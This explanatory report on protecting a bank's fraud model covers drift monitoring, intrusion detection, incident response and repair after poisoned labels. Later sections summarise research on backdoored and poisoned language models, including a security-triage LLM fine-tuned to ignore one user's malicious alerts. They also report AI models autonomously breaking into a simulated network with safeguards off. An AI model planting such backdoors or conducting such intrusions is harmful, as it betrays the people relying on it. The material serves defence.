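*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) reports that a value below 0.1 is customarily read as no substantial change, and a value of 0.25 or more as a substantial change. *Metric Hub* (2026) puts the upper limit at 0.2. Neither rule would alert the bank, although large payments have doubled from 100,000 to 200,000 a day.

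The fixed limits ignore how many payments are in the comparison. With ten bands and a large training set, chance alone produces an average index of about 9 divided by the number of new payments. For 50 payments that is 0.18, while for a million it is 0.000009. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data in which nothing had changed, with the alarm set at 0.2:

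| Records per day | Days with a false alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 300 or more | 0 |

*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) gives a formula for the index's standard error, so that a bank can test whether a change is larger than chance would produce. This helps with small batches. But with a million payments a day, even a trivial change would be statistically significant, so the bank still has to decide which changes matter. It could set a separate alarm on the share of large payments, where a missed fraud costs most.

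The bank should calculate the index separately for each channel, because a fault in one channel may barely change the index for all payments together. Suppose a tenth of all payments come through the app, with the same mix of sizes as the rest, and the app starts sending amounts in euros instead of cents. Nearly all its payments then fall into the lowest band. The index is about 1.7 for the app's payments alone, but only about 0.006 for all payments together. For any channel with only a few hundred payments, the bank should combine several days.

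The index also becomes infinite if a band is empty in one of the two periods, so the bank should raise an alarm directly when a new type of payment appears, instead of relying on the index.

Drift can also build up below the limit. *CredWise* (2026) compared loans from 2007 to 2016 with later ones. The index for the share of available credit that borrowers were using rose from 0.097 in 2017, just under the first limit, to 0.33 in 2018. A lender that plotted the index monthly might have seen the rise coming. The comparison doesn't show that any model's decisions got worse, since a feature can change a lot without affecting the outcome.

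Totals can also hide changes in the model's errors. In a simulated example from *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026), drift caused fewer payments to be wrongly declined in some customer groups and more in others. The average fraud loss rose only from 0.0227 to 0.0238 per transaction, below the alarm level of 0.0258.

### Waiting for the true labels

The bank uses drift statistics as a substitute for measuring how much fraud the model misses, which it can't do until customers report thefts. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this wait a blind period and simulated periods of 30 to 180 days with a public dataset of about 590,000 transactions. Monitoring without labels detected drift every time the inputs changed, but never when only the relationship between inputs and fraud changed.

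No statistic calculated from the inputs alone could have done so. If thieves learn to send stolen money in amounts and at times typical of rent, the payments look the same as before, but more of them are fraudulent. Some monitoring tools estimate recall from the model's confidence, but Solozobov points out that these estimates are usually too high after this kind of change.

Random checks are a labor-intensive remedy. The model normally misses 200 frauds among the nearly one million payments it passes, so analysts would have to check about 5,000 passed payments to find one missed fraud.

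Early reports are more useful. Suppose customers normally report 30% of missed frauds within three days, which makes 60 reports for each day's payments, give or take about eight by chance. If 90 reports arrive instead, the bank can estimate that it missed 300 frauds and that recall has fallen to 70%. The estimate assumes that customers report at their usual speed, so recall would appear to improve if victims were slow to notice a scam.

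### Telling drift from an attack

According to the NSA, gradual changes are more likely to be drift, and abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to be an attack. This rule is easy to apply but unreliable, because attacks can also cause gradual changes and drift can cause abrupt ones.

An attacker can poison data slowly enough to avoid a sudden change on any day. For example, a bribed contractor who marks three frauds a day as genuine puts 270 false labels into the 90-day training window. A backdoor causes no visible change until somebody uses the trigger.

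Accidents, however, can be abrupt. The NSA's own list of causes of drift includes an upstream system that switches from miles to kilometres, which would change the data overnight, much as the app fault did. The bank's risk estimates of two accidental errors and 0.2 cases of tampering a year also count against the rule. Even if every case of tampering were abrupt and only half of the errors were, five out of six abrupt changes would be accidents.

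The speed of a change is still a reason to investigate quickly, but other evidence is better at revealing the cause:

| Evidence | Drift | Accidental fault | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes and change logs | No relevant change | Often a recent, authorised release | A mismatch, or an edit that nobody can explain |
| Fixed test payments | Same scores | Different scores if they pass through the faulty part | Different scores if somebody altered the pipeline or model file |
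| Where the change appears | Often across many customers | Often in one app version, supplier or machine | Often in one person's labels, or in payments with an odd detail in common |
| Who gains | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular | The accounts that receive the stolen money |

No single row is conclusive. The bribed contractor's labels have valid signatures, and the fixed test payments don't contain the trigger phrase, so the first two rows would look normal. Once thieves start using the phrase, missed frauds rise from 200 to 280 a day. An analyst comparing the new victims' reports would find the same words repeated in the payment references and could then search the training labels for them.

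## Detecting intruders

Checks on data and models can reveal tampering only after it has happened. Intrusion detection can reveal an attacker earlier, perhaps while they are still copying the label store to see how it works. But a detector examines a huge number of harmless events for each hostile one, so most of its alarms will be false unless its designers plan for this. The invented bank's figures are again illustrative.

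### Known signatures and unusual behaviour

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes the two main strategies. One of them, signature detection, compares activity with a list of patterns from known attacks, such as the hash of a malicious file. (These signatures are unrelated to the digital signatures on the bank's label files.) It is fast and raises few false alarms, but it misses attacks that nobody has listed yet. When attackers uploaded the malicious LiteLLM releases in March 2026, no list contained their hashes. A company that updated its list the next day could have found the packages on its laptops, but the attackers might already have had the passwords.

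Anomaly detection learns what is normal for each user or computer and flags departures from it. It might have caught the LiteLLM attack on the first day, because an infected laptop would have sent data to an unfamiliar address. It can also catch an employee who misuses legitimate permissions. However, it misses intruders who behave like the owner of the account they have stolen, and it flags harmless changes, such as an analyst logging in from a new laptop.

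Axelsson also warned that an attacker can train such a system to treat hostile activity as normal. Suppose the bank's detector flags any account that reads more than three times its average daily number of labels over the previous 30 days. A thief who reads 5% more each day will be reading ten times as many after seven weeks, but will never exceed twice the 30-day average. The bank therefore needs a fixed limit on daily reads as well as a relative one.

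Most organisations use both strategies. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) argues that lists of known signs of intrusion are no longer enough on their own, because attackers change servers quickly and write custom programs that run only in a computer's memory.

### Hosts, networks, cloud accounts and data stores

Where a detector runs determines what it can observe:

| Place | Example of a known signature | Example of unusual behaviour | What monitoring there can miss |
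|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts (laptops and servers) | A file whose hash matches known malware | The training job starts a program it has never run before | Devices that can't run the monitoring software |
| Networks | A connection to a server that criminals have used | A training machine sends 90 gigabytes to a new address | The contents of encrypted traffic, and anything that happens inside one machine |
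| Cloud accounts | A login from an address on a blocklist | An engineer's account creates ten new access keys | A thief who uses a stolen key much as its owner does |
| Data stores | A database command from a known attack tool | An analyst reads 40,000 labels instead of the usual 200 | False labels that an authorised person enters at a normal pace |

Many firms rely heavily on endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that records what programs do on each host and reports suspicious activity. In its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, describes intruders who avoid EDR by working from routers and other network devices that can't run it. Mandiant also found attackers targeting hypervisors, the software that lets one physical machine run several virtual ones. From the hypervisor, attackers can copy a virtual machine's disk without logging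 in to that machine, so EDR inside it records nothing.

The bank's training job runs on a cloud company's virtual machines. The bank can't monitor the hypervisor beneath them, so it has to rely on the cloud company to do that. It can still watch its own data stores closely, which is useful because most ways of changing the fraud model involve altering the labels, the pipeline's code, the packages or the model file.

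### Events worth logging

A general security product won't know that a change to 60 fraud labels matters more than a change to 60 holiday requests. The bank has to tell it which events around its AI data deserve attention:

| Event | Why the bank logs it | Possible harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A write to the data from outside the pipeline's own identity | Only approved programs and analysts should write there | An engineer repairs a failed batch by hand |
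| A bulk change to labels | It can change the model at Sunday's training | Analysts reclassify a type of scam |
| A replaced model file | It changes decisions at once, without any training | Staff return to last week's model |
| An unusual bulk read | Somebody may be stealing data or studying which frauds the model catches | Auditors take their yearly sample |
| A new package version | Its code runs with the training job's permissions | A routine security fix |
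| A log that stops | An intruder may be hiding the next step | A full disk |
| Any use of a decoy credential | Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it | A curious employee tries it |

Each log entry needs to include the account, device, time, program and records affected. If a label was changed, the entry should also include the old and new values so that staff can undo it.

Intruders often clear the logs on a machine they control. Mandiant recommends sending log entries to a central store immediately and raising an alert when a log stops unexpectedly. The bank could have every machine send a short message each minute, even when nothing has happened, and raise an alarm if any machine sends nothing for five minutes.

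A decoy credential is a password or access key that the bank plants where a thief would look. For example, a file on a training machine could contain what appears to be an administrator's password for the label store. The password opens nothing, but any attempt to use it raises an alarm. Code that collects every password on a machine, as the malicious LiteLLM releases did, would collect the decoy too. The alarm would sound only if the thief tried the decoy, so it would miss the bribed contractor, who has a working account and would never try it.

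AI tools on developers' machines need logging as well. QUIETVAULT, a credential-stealing program that Mandiant investigated, looked for AI command-line tools on the victim's computer and used them to search for keys to GitHub and npm. A log of the instructions these tools receive would help investigators spot such a search.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose the bank's systems record 10 million events a day, of which 10 are hostile. A detector has a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, which sounds excellent. Each day it raises

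10 × 0.99 ≈ 10 true alarms

9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 false alarms

so only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. If an analyst needs five minutes for each alarm, checking them all would take more than 100 people working eight-hour days.

In general, if *p* is the share of events that are hostile (the base rate), *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

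For half the alarms to be real, there must be as many true alarms as false ones. This requires a false positive rate of 9.9 / 9,999,990, or about one in a million, which is a thousand times lower than the detector's rate. Better recall hardly helps, since catching every intrusion would add only one true alarm every ten days.

People tend to overlook the base rate when they judge a detector, which Axelsson called the base-rate fallacy. His example was a small office whose computers made a million log entries a day, 20 of them caused by intruders. If a detector caught all 20 and had a false positive rate of one in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it caught 70% of them instead, that share would fall only to 58%.

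Even if half of a detector's alarms are real, that may be too few for staff to trust it. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would lose faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time. If staff ignore a detector's alarms, its recall is zero in practice, even if it scored well in laboratory tests.

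Even if the bank faced 100 hostile events a day instead of 10, only about 1% of the alarms would be real. Axelsson expected false alarms to keep outnumbering real ones because faster computers would produce more log entries, while intrusions would probably not increase as quickly.

### Combining three weak signals

The bank can escape much of this problem by judging accounts over a whole day instead of judging single events. Suppose 400 accounts can reach its AI data. Three signals are each too common to justify waking anybody:

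| Signal on one account within a day (illustrative) | Harmless accounts that show it each day | False alarms a day | Chance that a label thief shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login from a new device | 2% | 8 | 90% |
| Reads over ten times its usual number of labels | 1% | 4 | 90% |
| Changes labels on payments not queued for review | 1% | 4 | 90% |

Separately, these signals would produce 16 false alarms a day, or about 5,800 a year, to catch a kind of tampering that the bank expects once in five years. If the signals are independent, the chance that a harmless account shows all three on the same day is

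0.02 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000002

With 400 accounts, legitimate use triggers all three warning signs together about once in three and a half years. A thief triggers all three 73% of the time. If tampering happens once every five years on average, about one combined alarm in three would be real, which is often enough to justify a phone call at night.

Requiring all three signals misses 27% of thieves. Requiring any two would catch 97% and produce one false alarm every five days, so the bank could have an analyst review the alarms the next morning.

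Suppose a thief with an analyst's password logs in from an unknown computer at 2:10 on a Thursday morning, reads 40,000 labels at 2:25, and has marked 60 old frauds as genuine by 2:50. A combined alarm for these events reaches the on-call engineer three days before Sunday's training. The engineer phones the analyst on a number the bank already holds, because the thief might answer an email.

In practice, the signals won't be fully independent. An analyst who gets a new laptop for a data clean-up project may trigger all three signals on the first day. If this happened once a month, the bank would have 12 false alarms a year instead of one every few years. It could still check each one in minutes against a list of approved projects. The bribed contractor would trigger none of the signals, because they use their usual computer and change only the payments assigned to them.

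### What machine-learning detectors have proved

Published scores for machine-learning detectors are often close to perfect. Many come from CICIDS2017, a public dataset recorded over five days on a test network where researchers staged attacks. Each record is a flow, a summary of one exchange of data between two computers. *Explainable AI-Driven Cyber Risk Analytics and Model Reliability Assessment for Intelligent Governance* (Haque, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) reports a detector that misclassified 11 of 4,500 flows when separating ordinary traffic from attacks that flood a system with requests.

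More than half of those 4,500 flows were attacks. A detector with 99% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would look excellent in this test, with about 99.9% of its alarms real, but at the bank only one in 1,000 of its alarms would be real. The test was also too small to measure a low false positive rate. Even if all 11 mistakes were missed attacks, so that none of the roughly 1,900 harmless flows raised an alarm, the true false positive rate could still be one in 640.

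Showing with 95% confidence that a false positive rate is below one in a million requires about three million harmless events without a false alarm. The CICIDS2017 dataset is too small for this. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) counted 1,432,904 harmless flows in a corrected version after removing duplicates and contradictory records.

The original dataset also contains many errors. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), a survey, lists duplicated packets, wrongly constructed flows, inconsistent timestamps and labelling problems in CICIDS2017 and its 2018 successor. *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* (2025) adds that the software that extracted the flows misinterpreted TCP, the basic protocol for internet connections, so other datasets made with it may have similar flaws. Duplicates can inflate a detector's test score, and *Adversarial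 Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* cites research showing that the dataset's errors change detectors' scores substantially. Corrected versions exist.

Comparing published scores is also risky because detectors may not have been tested on the same data. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) found that researchers had used different versions of the CICIDS2017 dataset, some of which left out whole types of attack, so a detector may have scored higher only because its test was easier.

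There is less evidence from live networks, and it is mixed. Haque and colleagues cite a study of American practitioners in energy, water and transport that found better results with AI-driven detection than with conventional methods. They also cite a study of control networks in US infrastructure that found models performed worse as traffic changed, the same kind of drift that affects the bank's fraud model. Neither finding includes the false positive rate that a buyer needs.

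A bank can measure a new detector's false positive rate itself. It could run the detector on its own traffic for a few weeks without acting on the alarms, and hire testers to stage some intrusions during that time. At 10 million events a day, a detector with a false positive rate of one in a million would raise about ten false alarms daily, while one with a rate of 0.1% would raise about 10,000, so one day's traffic would be enough to tell them apart.

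### Poisoned security tools

Some security teams use language models to sort alarms and dismiss the false ones, which makes the models targets. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) tests whether poisoned fine-tuning data could make such a model ignore one user.

Researchers wrote 1,000 artificial alerts about suspicious programs, 850 of them harmless. To poison the data, they added 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice and labelled them all harmless. They then fine-tuned two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and Qwen3 with 4 billion.

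| Version | Overall accuracy, Llama / Qwen | Alice's malicious alerts dismissed, Llama / Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 18.0% / 17.3% | 0% / 0% |
| Fine-tuned on clean data | 96% / 86% | 20% / 71% |
| Fine-tuned on poisoned data | 82.7% / 82.7% | 100% / 100% |

A team that compared the poisoned models only with the originals would see a large improvement and might adopt a poisoned model. Karlsen and Eilertsen conclude that the poisoning created a reliable backdoor. The clean models' results weaken that conclusion, at least for Qwen, because the clean Qwen model dismissed 71% of Alice's alerts.

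The experiment can't show that the blind spot was specific to Alice, because Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report how the poisoned models handled other users' malicious alerts. The accuracy figures are what one would expect if the poisoned models called every alert harmless and the untuned Qwen model called every alert malicious. Both poisoned models scored 82.7%, and the untuned model scored the remaining 17.3%. A program that dismissed every alert would score about 85%, slightly more than the poisoned models, because 85% of the original alerts were harmless. Karlsen and Eilertsen do acknowledge that their alerts were artificial and much simpler than real ones.

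The result is a good reason not to choose a security model by its overall accuracy. The bank should measure recall on malicious alerts separately. It could also change only the user's name in each test alert and check that the model gives the same answer. That test would expose a blind spot for a particular employee, but not one triggered by a detail the bank didn't think to vary. The bank also shouldn't let a model dismiss certain alarms, such as the use of a decoy credential.

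### How long intruders go unnoticed

Detection speed is usually measured by dwell time, the number of days between an intruder's arrival and the victim's discovery of the intrusion. Mandiant puts the global median at 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. The figure comes from more than 500,000 hours of the company's own investigations of targeted attacks in 2025. It leaves out intrusions that nobody discovered and those that victims handled without Mandiant, so it isn't an estimate for all organisations.

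Victims found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52% of cases. Outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers did so in the other 14%, usually to demand money. According to CSO Online's *Faster attacks and ‘recovery denial’ ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026), the median time to detection was 9 days when victims found the intrusion themselves and 25 days when outsiders told them.

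The overall median dwell time, or how long an intrusion goes unnoticed, is a poor guide to attackers who want to stay hidden, because it includes extortionists who reveal themselves by sending a note. The median was 122 days for espionage and also for North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs under false identities and so have legitimate accounts from the start. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives attackers lasting access to network devices, went unnoticed for an average of 393 days.

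Someone who secretly alters fraud labels is more like a spy than an extortionist, so the bank's risk estimate may be optimistic in assuming that half of all tampering incidents would end within 14 days. At €100,000 a day, an incident lasting 122 days would cost €12.2 million. However, 122 days is probably too pessimistic for tampering on that scale, because customers report the stolen money, which leaves a trail that espionage doesn't.

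These figures also affect how long the bank should keep its logs. Many organisations delete them after 90 days. In more than half of the espionage cases, that would have erased the record of how the intruder got in before anybody started looking. Kutscher recommends keeping logs well beyond 90 days. Keeping them for 400 days would cover the average BRICKSTORM case, though not the longer ones.

When criminals want quick money, one group often breaks in and passes its access to another, which then steals or encrypts the data. Mandiant found that the median time between the break-in and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. It therefore advises security teams to treat even routine malware alerts as urgent. A team with 10,000 false alarms a day would have to combine its signals and remove the noisiest rules before it could follow that advice.

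### Intrusions run by AI

In November 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested how well AI models could break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to build. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network had stronger security than its earlier simulations and no planted way in. The models worked without human help.

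OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, while the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs it finished, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

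Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The AI Security Institute had also switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public versions from helping with attacks. In an earlier report, the institute noted that its simulations lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts. The results therefore show how quickly a model can get through a well-built network when nobody responds, but not whether a competent security team would have noticed and stopped it.

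The attack times are still alarmingly short compared with Mandiant's detection times. An attacker who needed 15.4 hours would finish more than eight days before the typical victim in Mandiant's data found an intruder without outside help. At the bank, someone who broke in on Saturday morning could change labels that afternoon, before the head of fraud operations signed the list for Sunday's training. If staff didn't see the alarm until Monday's shift, the training would already have run.

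The low cost of attacks matters as much as their speed, because it means attackers can afford to fail repeatedly. Suppose a defended network stopped 99 of every 100 attempts and each attempt cost $168. One success would cost an attacker about $16,800 on average, less than a fifth of what label tampering could bring in on a single day at the bank. This assumes that defenders learn nothing from the failed attempts, so investigating them could make success more expensive.

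In February 2026, the institute estimated that the length of the security tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Task length is the time a human expert would need.

Real attacks have been slower to change. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that nobody had observed a rise in attacks comparable to that summer's record number of software fixes. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses and often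 used cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Safeguards on the public version of one company's model offer little protection against attackers who use a different one.

Dave Chismon, a senior official at the agency, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker whose AI agent fails can try again, but a bank whose agent wrongly shuts down the payment system has caused its own outage. Automatic responses are safer when they are narrow and easy to reverse. For example, a system could suspend one account's permission to change labels when all three weak signals appear.

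Detection time alone therefore doesn't fully measure how well a bank is protected. In *SoK*, a review of AI in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) propose judging systems partly by the time from detection to containment, when the intruder can do no more damage. If the bank's alarm sounds at 2:50 and nobody suspends the account until 9:00, the thief has another six hours and ten minutes to change labels.

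## Responding, recovering and rehearsing

Suppose a thief logs in to the invented bank with an analyst's password one Saturday and changes 5,000 recent fraud labels to "genuine" without setting off an alarm. Sunday's training uses the altered labels, and the fraud model's recall falls from 80% to 60%. The bank hasn't yet introduced its daily test payments, and nobody notices until a Tuesday 23 days after that training, when an analyst opens an old case and finds the label "genuine" on a fraud she had confirmed herself. By then the bank has lost an extra €2.3 million and trained four models on the altered labels. All the bank's figures are illustrative.

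### The order of work

1. Limit the model's authority. Within half an hour, a payment goes through only if the model and the old fixed rules both pass it.
2. Preserve evidence. Staff copy the logs, the label store and the four model files to a place that ordinary administrators can't change, and switch off the job that deletes old snapshots.
3. Revoke credentials. They cancel the analyst's password and every key the account could have read, all at once.
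4. Date the first bad change.
5. Trace every dataset and model that the change reached.
6. Restore the labels from the last clean snapshot.
7. Retrain the model.
8. Test it.
9. Return it to service, and keep the previous model ready for two weeks in case staff have to switch back.

The bank should run the fixed rules alongside the model instead of turning the model off. The rules catch half the fraud, so relying on them alone would raise the extra loss from €100,000 a day to €150,000. Using both catches at least 60%, and would catch 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% if the model and the rules missed frauds independently. Together they hold up to 9,600 payments a day, just within the 10,000 that the analysts can review.

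Staff copy the logs before they cancel the stolen password because cancelling it warns the thief, who may have another way in and could erase the traces. Copying logs takes minutes, but copying whole disks can take hours, which is too long for the bank to leave the password working. If the thief is changing labels at that moment, staff must cancel the password before copying the logs. In either case, they must cancel it before anyone restores the labels, or the thief can change them again.

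The log gives the date of the edit that the analyst found, but the thief may have made others earlier. Staff therefore compare each night's snapshot with the next and look for changes that don't match an approved correction. They find none before Saturday, so they treat Friday night's snapshot as clean.

That snapshot also contains the model trained on the Sunday before the attack. If recall falls by half a percentage point for each extra week, this 30-day-old model will catch about 78% of fraud. Staff can load it on Tuesday evening, which cuts the extra loss to €10,000 a day and gives them time to do the remaining steps properly.

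Tracing shows that the false labels affected the bank's test data as well as the four models, because the test data came from the same label store. The models have also damaged the newer labels, because they let through an extra 200 frauds a day, or 4,600 in all, and the store lists a payment as genuine until somebody reports it.

Friday's snapshot therefore covers only 65 of the 90 days in the training window, and staff have to recheck the other 25. They run the old model on the payments that the suspect models passed. If it flags 1,200 a day over the 23 days, the analysts have 27,600 payments to review. They can do about 4,000 extra reviews a day, so they need a week. The review also identifies victims who don't yet know they have lost money.

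Before retraining, staff set aside 1,000 of the 5,000 frauds whose labels the thief changed. A sound new model should catch these about as often as it catches similar frauds, while the suspect models would probably let many of them through. Staff also test with 3,000 other frauds, enough that chance shifts the measured recall by only about 0.7 percentage points, so a model still at 75% would stand out clearly.

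### How long to keep snapshots

The bank keeps snapshots for 30 days. On the Tuesday of the discovery, Friday's copy is about 25 days old, and the deletion job would have removed it the following Sunday. If the analyst had opened the case a week later, every remaining snapshot would have contained the false labels.

Those labels would have stayed in the training data until the 90-day window moved past them, and would have gone into nine more trainings after the first four. At €100,000 a day, the 66 days from that Tuesday would cost up to €6.6 million, although the harm would shrink as the older labels dropped out. The bank could instead use its change log to reverse the edits, if the thief made every change through the normal system and never reached the log. Staff can use a snapshot to check both conditions.

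Snapshots therefore have to last longer than tampering is likely to go unnoticed, plus the time needed to investigate. The bank's risk estimates assumed that half of all tampering incidents end within 14 days and one in twenty lasts more than 72. On the same assumption:

| Snapshots kept for (illustrative) | Tampering incidents that outlast every clean copy |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 22% |
| 90 days | 3% |
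| 180 days | 0.5% |

The later rows depend on a guess about rare cases. If label thieves stayed hidden as long as the spies in Mandiant's investigations, half of them would still be hidden when copies kept for 122 days were deleted. The bank could keep daily copies for 30 days and weekly copies for 400 days, the same period as its logs. At 90 gigabytes each, these would take up about 8 terabytes and fit on one large hard disk. Saturday night is the best time for the weekly copy because it then records exactly the data used in Sunday's training.

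The bank should keep at least one set of copies with a different supplier, under an account that nobody uses for daily work. Otherwise, an intruder who could delete the snapshots could do so before changing any labels, leaving the bank unable to restore them.

### Retraining from clean data

The bank can retrain its model in ten hours on eight GPUs, so it has little reason to try anything else. Developers of large language models have a strong interest in cheaper repairs, because retraining can cost millions.

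*Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a study of models that control physical equipment, treats partial retraining as the best achievable repair. The method restores the checkpoint saved just before the attack and repeats the later training with clean data, which gives a model equivalent to the one that training would have produced without the attack. The computation needed grows with the amount of training repeated, so removing the effects of poisoned data that arrived in the last tenth of a run takes about a tenth of the run's computation.

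Retraining works only if somebody finds the poison first. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) compares three ways of choosing what to remove from 45,000 training images, some of which carried a small visual trigger:

| Method | Images removed | Share of those that were poisoned | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad detection rule, then retraining | 675 | 58.4% | 92.8% | 1.0% |
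| Strict detection rule, then retraining | 366 | 100% | 92.9% | 1.3% |
| A "blind" method | 450 | 0.2% | 80.5% | 95.1% |

The strict rule left about 40 of the poisoned images, almost a tenth, and the attack still failed, but that won't always happen. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, warn that unidentified poison can put the trigger back into the new model. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) likewise says that a simply retrained model is not a gold standard when some of the bad data remain. Since the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, the bank should ask how many false labels it could have missed. Even if it found a high percentage of them, many could remain if the total was large.

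### Further training on clean data

A developer can also keep the poisoned model and train it further on clean examples. This takes little compute, and one of the backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested slowly faded as a result, but the command-running backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted survived.

*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) reports another backdoor that was hard to remove, this one in a retriever, the program that finds documents for an AI search agent. The system scored 54 out of 100 on ordinary questions and 26 on questions with the trigger. A large gap remained after researchers trained the retriever on 27,500 clean examples for 5 to 30 passes, in some runs first deleting the 30% of weights closest to zero.

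Some defenders try to remove an unknown backdoor by planting a second one whose trigger they know, then training the model to ignore it. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, running 115 experiments on an open-weight model with 8 billion weights. Planting the second backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time. In some other runs, the original trigger set off the new backdoor's action instead.

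Removing the second backdoor then stopped most of the original attacks that still worked. When the researchers trained the model to carry on with the user's task, the original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When they trained it to announce the trigger and refuse, the rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs.

The same approach failed on the retriever's backdoor. The researchers planted a second backdoor that worked every time and then removed it completely, but the original persisted. The two studies used different kinds of model and attack, so it isn't clear which result is typical. A defender who doesn't know the original trigger also can't test whether the approach has worked, so even a 95% success rate is hard to rely on for an agent with broad permissions.

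### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning changes a trained model's weights to remove the influence of chosen examples without retraining it from scratch. One common method reverses normal training by adjusting the weights to increase the model's error on the poisoned examples, and stops before the model gets worse at everything else.

Removing the effects of about 1,000 poisoned examples from a text-summarising model takes only 30 to 40 minutes on one GPU, according to *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026). The software checks the model's summaries every ten steps and returns to the previous checkpoint if their quality drops below 95% of the original score.

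It is much less certain whether unlearning removes the poison. *Position* (2026) describes experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025) in which existing methods often failed to remove the bad behaviour, even though the defender knew every poisoned example. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from the same work, that unlearning can't fully clean a poisoned model.

*MUBox* (2025) tests a case close to the bank's, in which an attacker had changed labels in a set of images. One method kept the model accurate when it had to unlearn 2,500 images but not 5,000. Another did well, and results varied a good deal with the type of attack. Methods are improving, though, and Schoepf and Foster's, designed for defenders who have found only some of the poisoned data, cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

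*Subtract the Corruption* (2025) deals with the situation the bank would face if its snapshots had expired and its training data were gone. The defender needs only the model and some fresh examples of the same kind of corruption. Training a copy of the model on those examples makes the fault worse and moves the weights from *w* to *w*<sub>bad</sub>. The defender then moves the original weights the opposite way:

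*w*<sub>new</sub> = *w* − *α*(*w*<sub>bad</sub> − *w*)

where *α* sets the size of the move. The method assumes that the model learned the corruption as a more or less separate task, which is a hypothesis.

On this evidence, unlearning is a reasonable stopgap for a model too expensive to retrain, as long as somebody keeps its permissions narrow in the meantime. The bank's downloaded language model needs neither unlearning nor retraining. Staff can download the signed original again if they find that somebody has altered their copy, or switch to another model if the original has a backdoor.

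### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

The bank got through Tuesday because its fixed rules still worked and its analysts had time to review what the rules held. Shelby argues that firms often lack both, and that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". People can take over from a model only if the firm still employs enough of them, they still know how to do the work without the model, and they practise.

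Suppose the bank's managers had cut the team of analysts by half because it could review 10,000 payments a day but reviewed fewer than 6,000. On a normal day, most of the lost capacity would have seemed unnecessary. On the Tuesday of the incident, 4,600 held payments would have gone unreviewed, and the bank would have broken its two-hour limit on waiting. Shelby gives the example of a firm whose AI assistant answers customers' questions. The firm can manage without the assistant while it has a staffed contact centre, but each round of cuts there makes the assistant harder to replace.

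Skill can be lost even without cuts. If nobody has updated the fixed rules for two years, they may now catch 35% of fraud, although the risk register still lists 50%. Shelby would classify a model with such a fallback as irreducible, regardless of the register entry, and would report the discrepancy as a serious finding.

This is an argument from experience and common sense, and Shelby offers no data on how often fallbacks fail. Shelby also doesn't say how much practice is enough, and practice costs money. Running the rules alone for two hours would let through about €12,500 more fraud than usual. Running them silently beside the model costs almost nothing and would reveal that they had gone stale, but it wouldn't show whether the analysts could cope. The bank could do the silent test every week and the live one twice a year.

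### Reporting deadlines

While staff repair the model, the bank also has to report the incident. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets three deadlines for major incidents under DORA:

| Report | Deadline | Some of the required contents |
|---|---|---|
| Initial notification | Four hours after the firm classifies the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after it becomes aware of it | How and when the firm discovered it, and whether it has activated its continuity plan |
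| Intermediate report | 72 hours after the initial notification, even if nothing has changed | When the incident occurred, its type, and the effect on clients' money |
| Final report | One month after the intermediate report or its latest update | Root causes, costs and losses |

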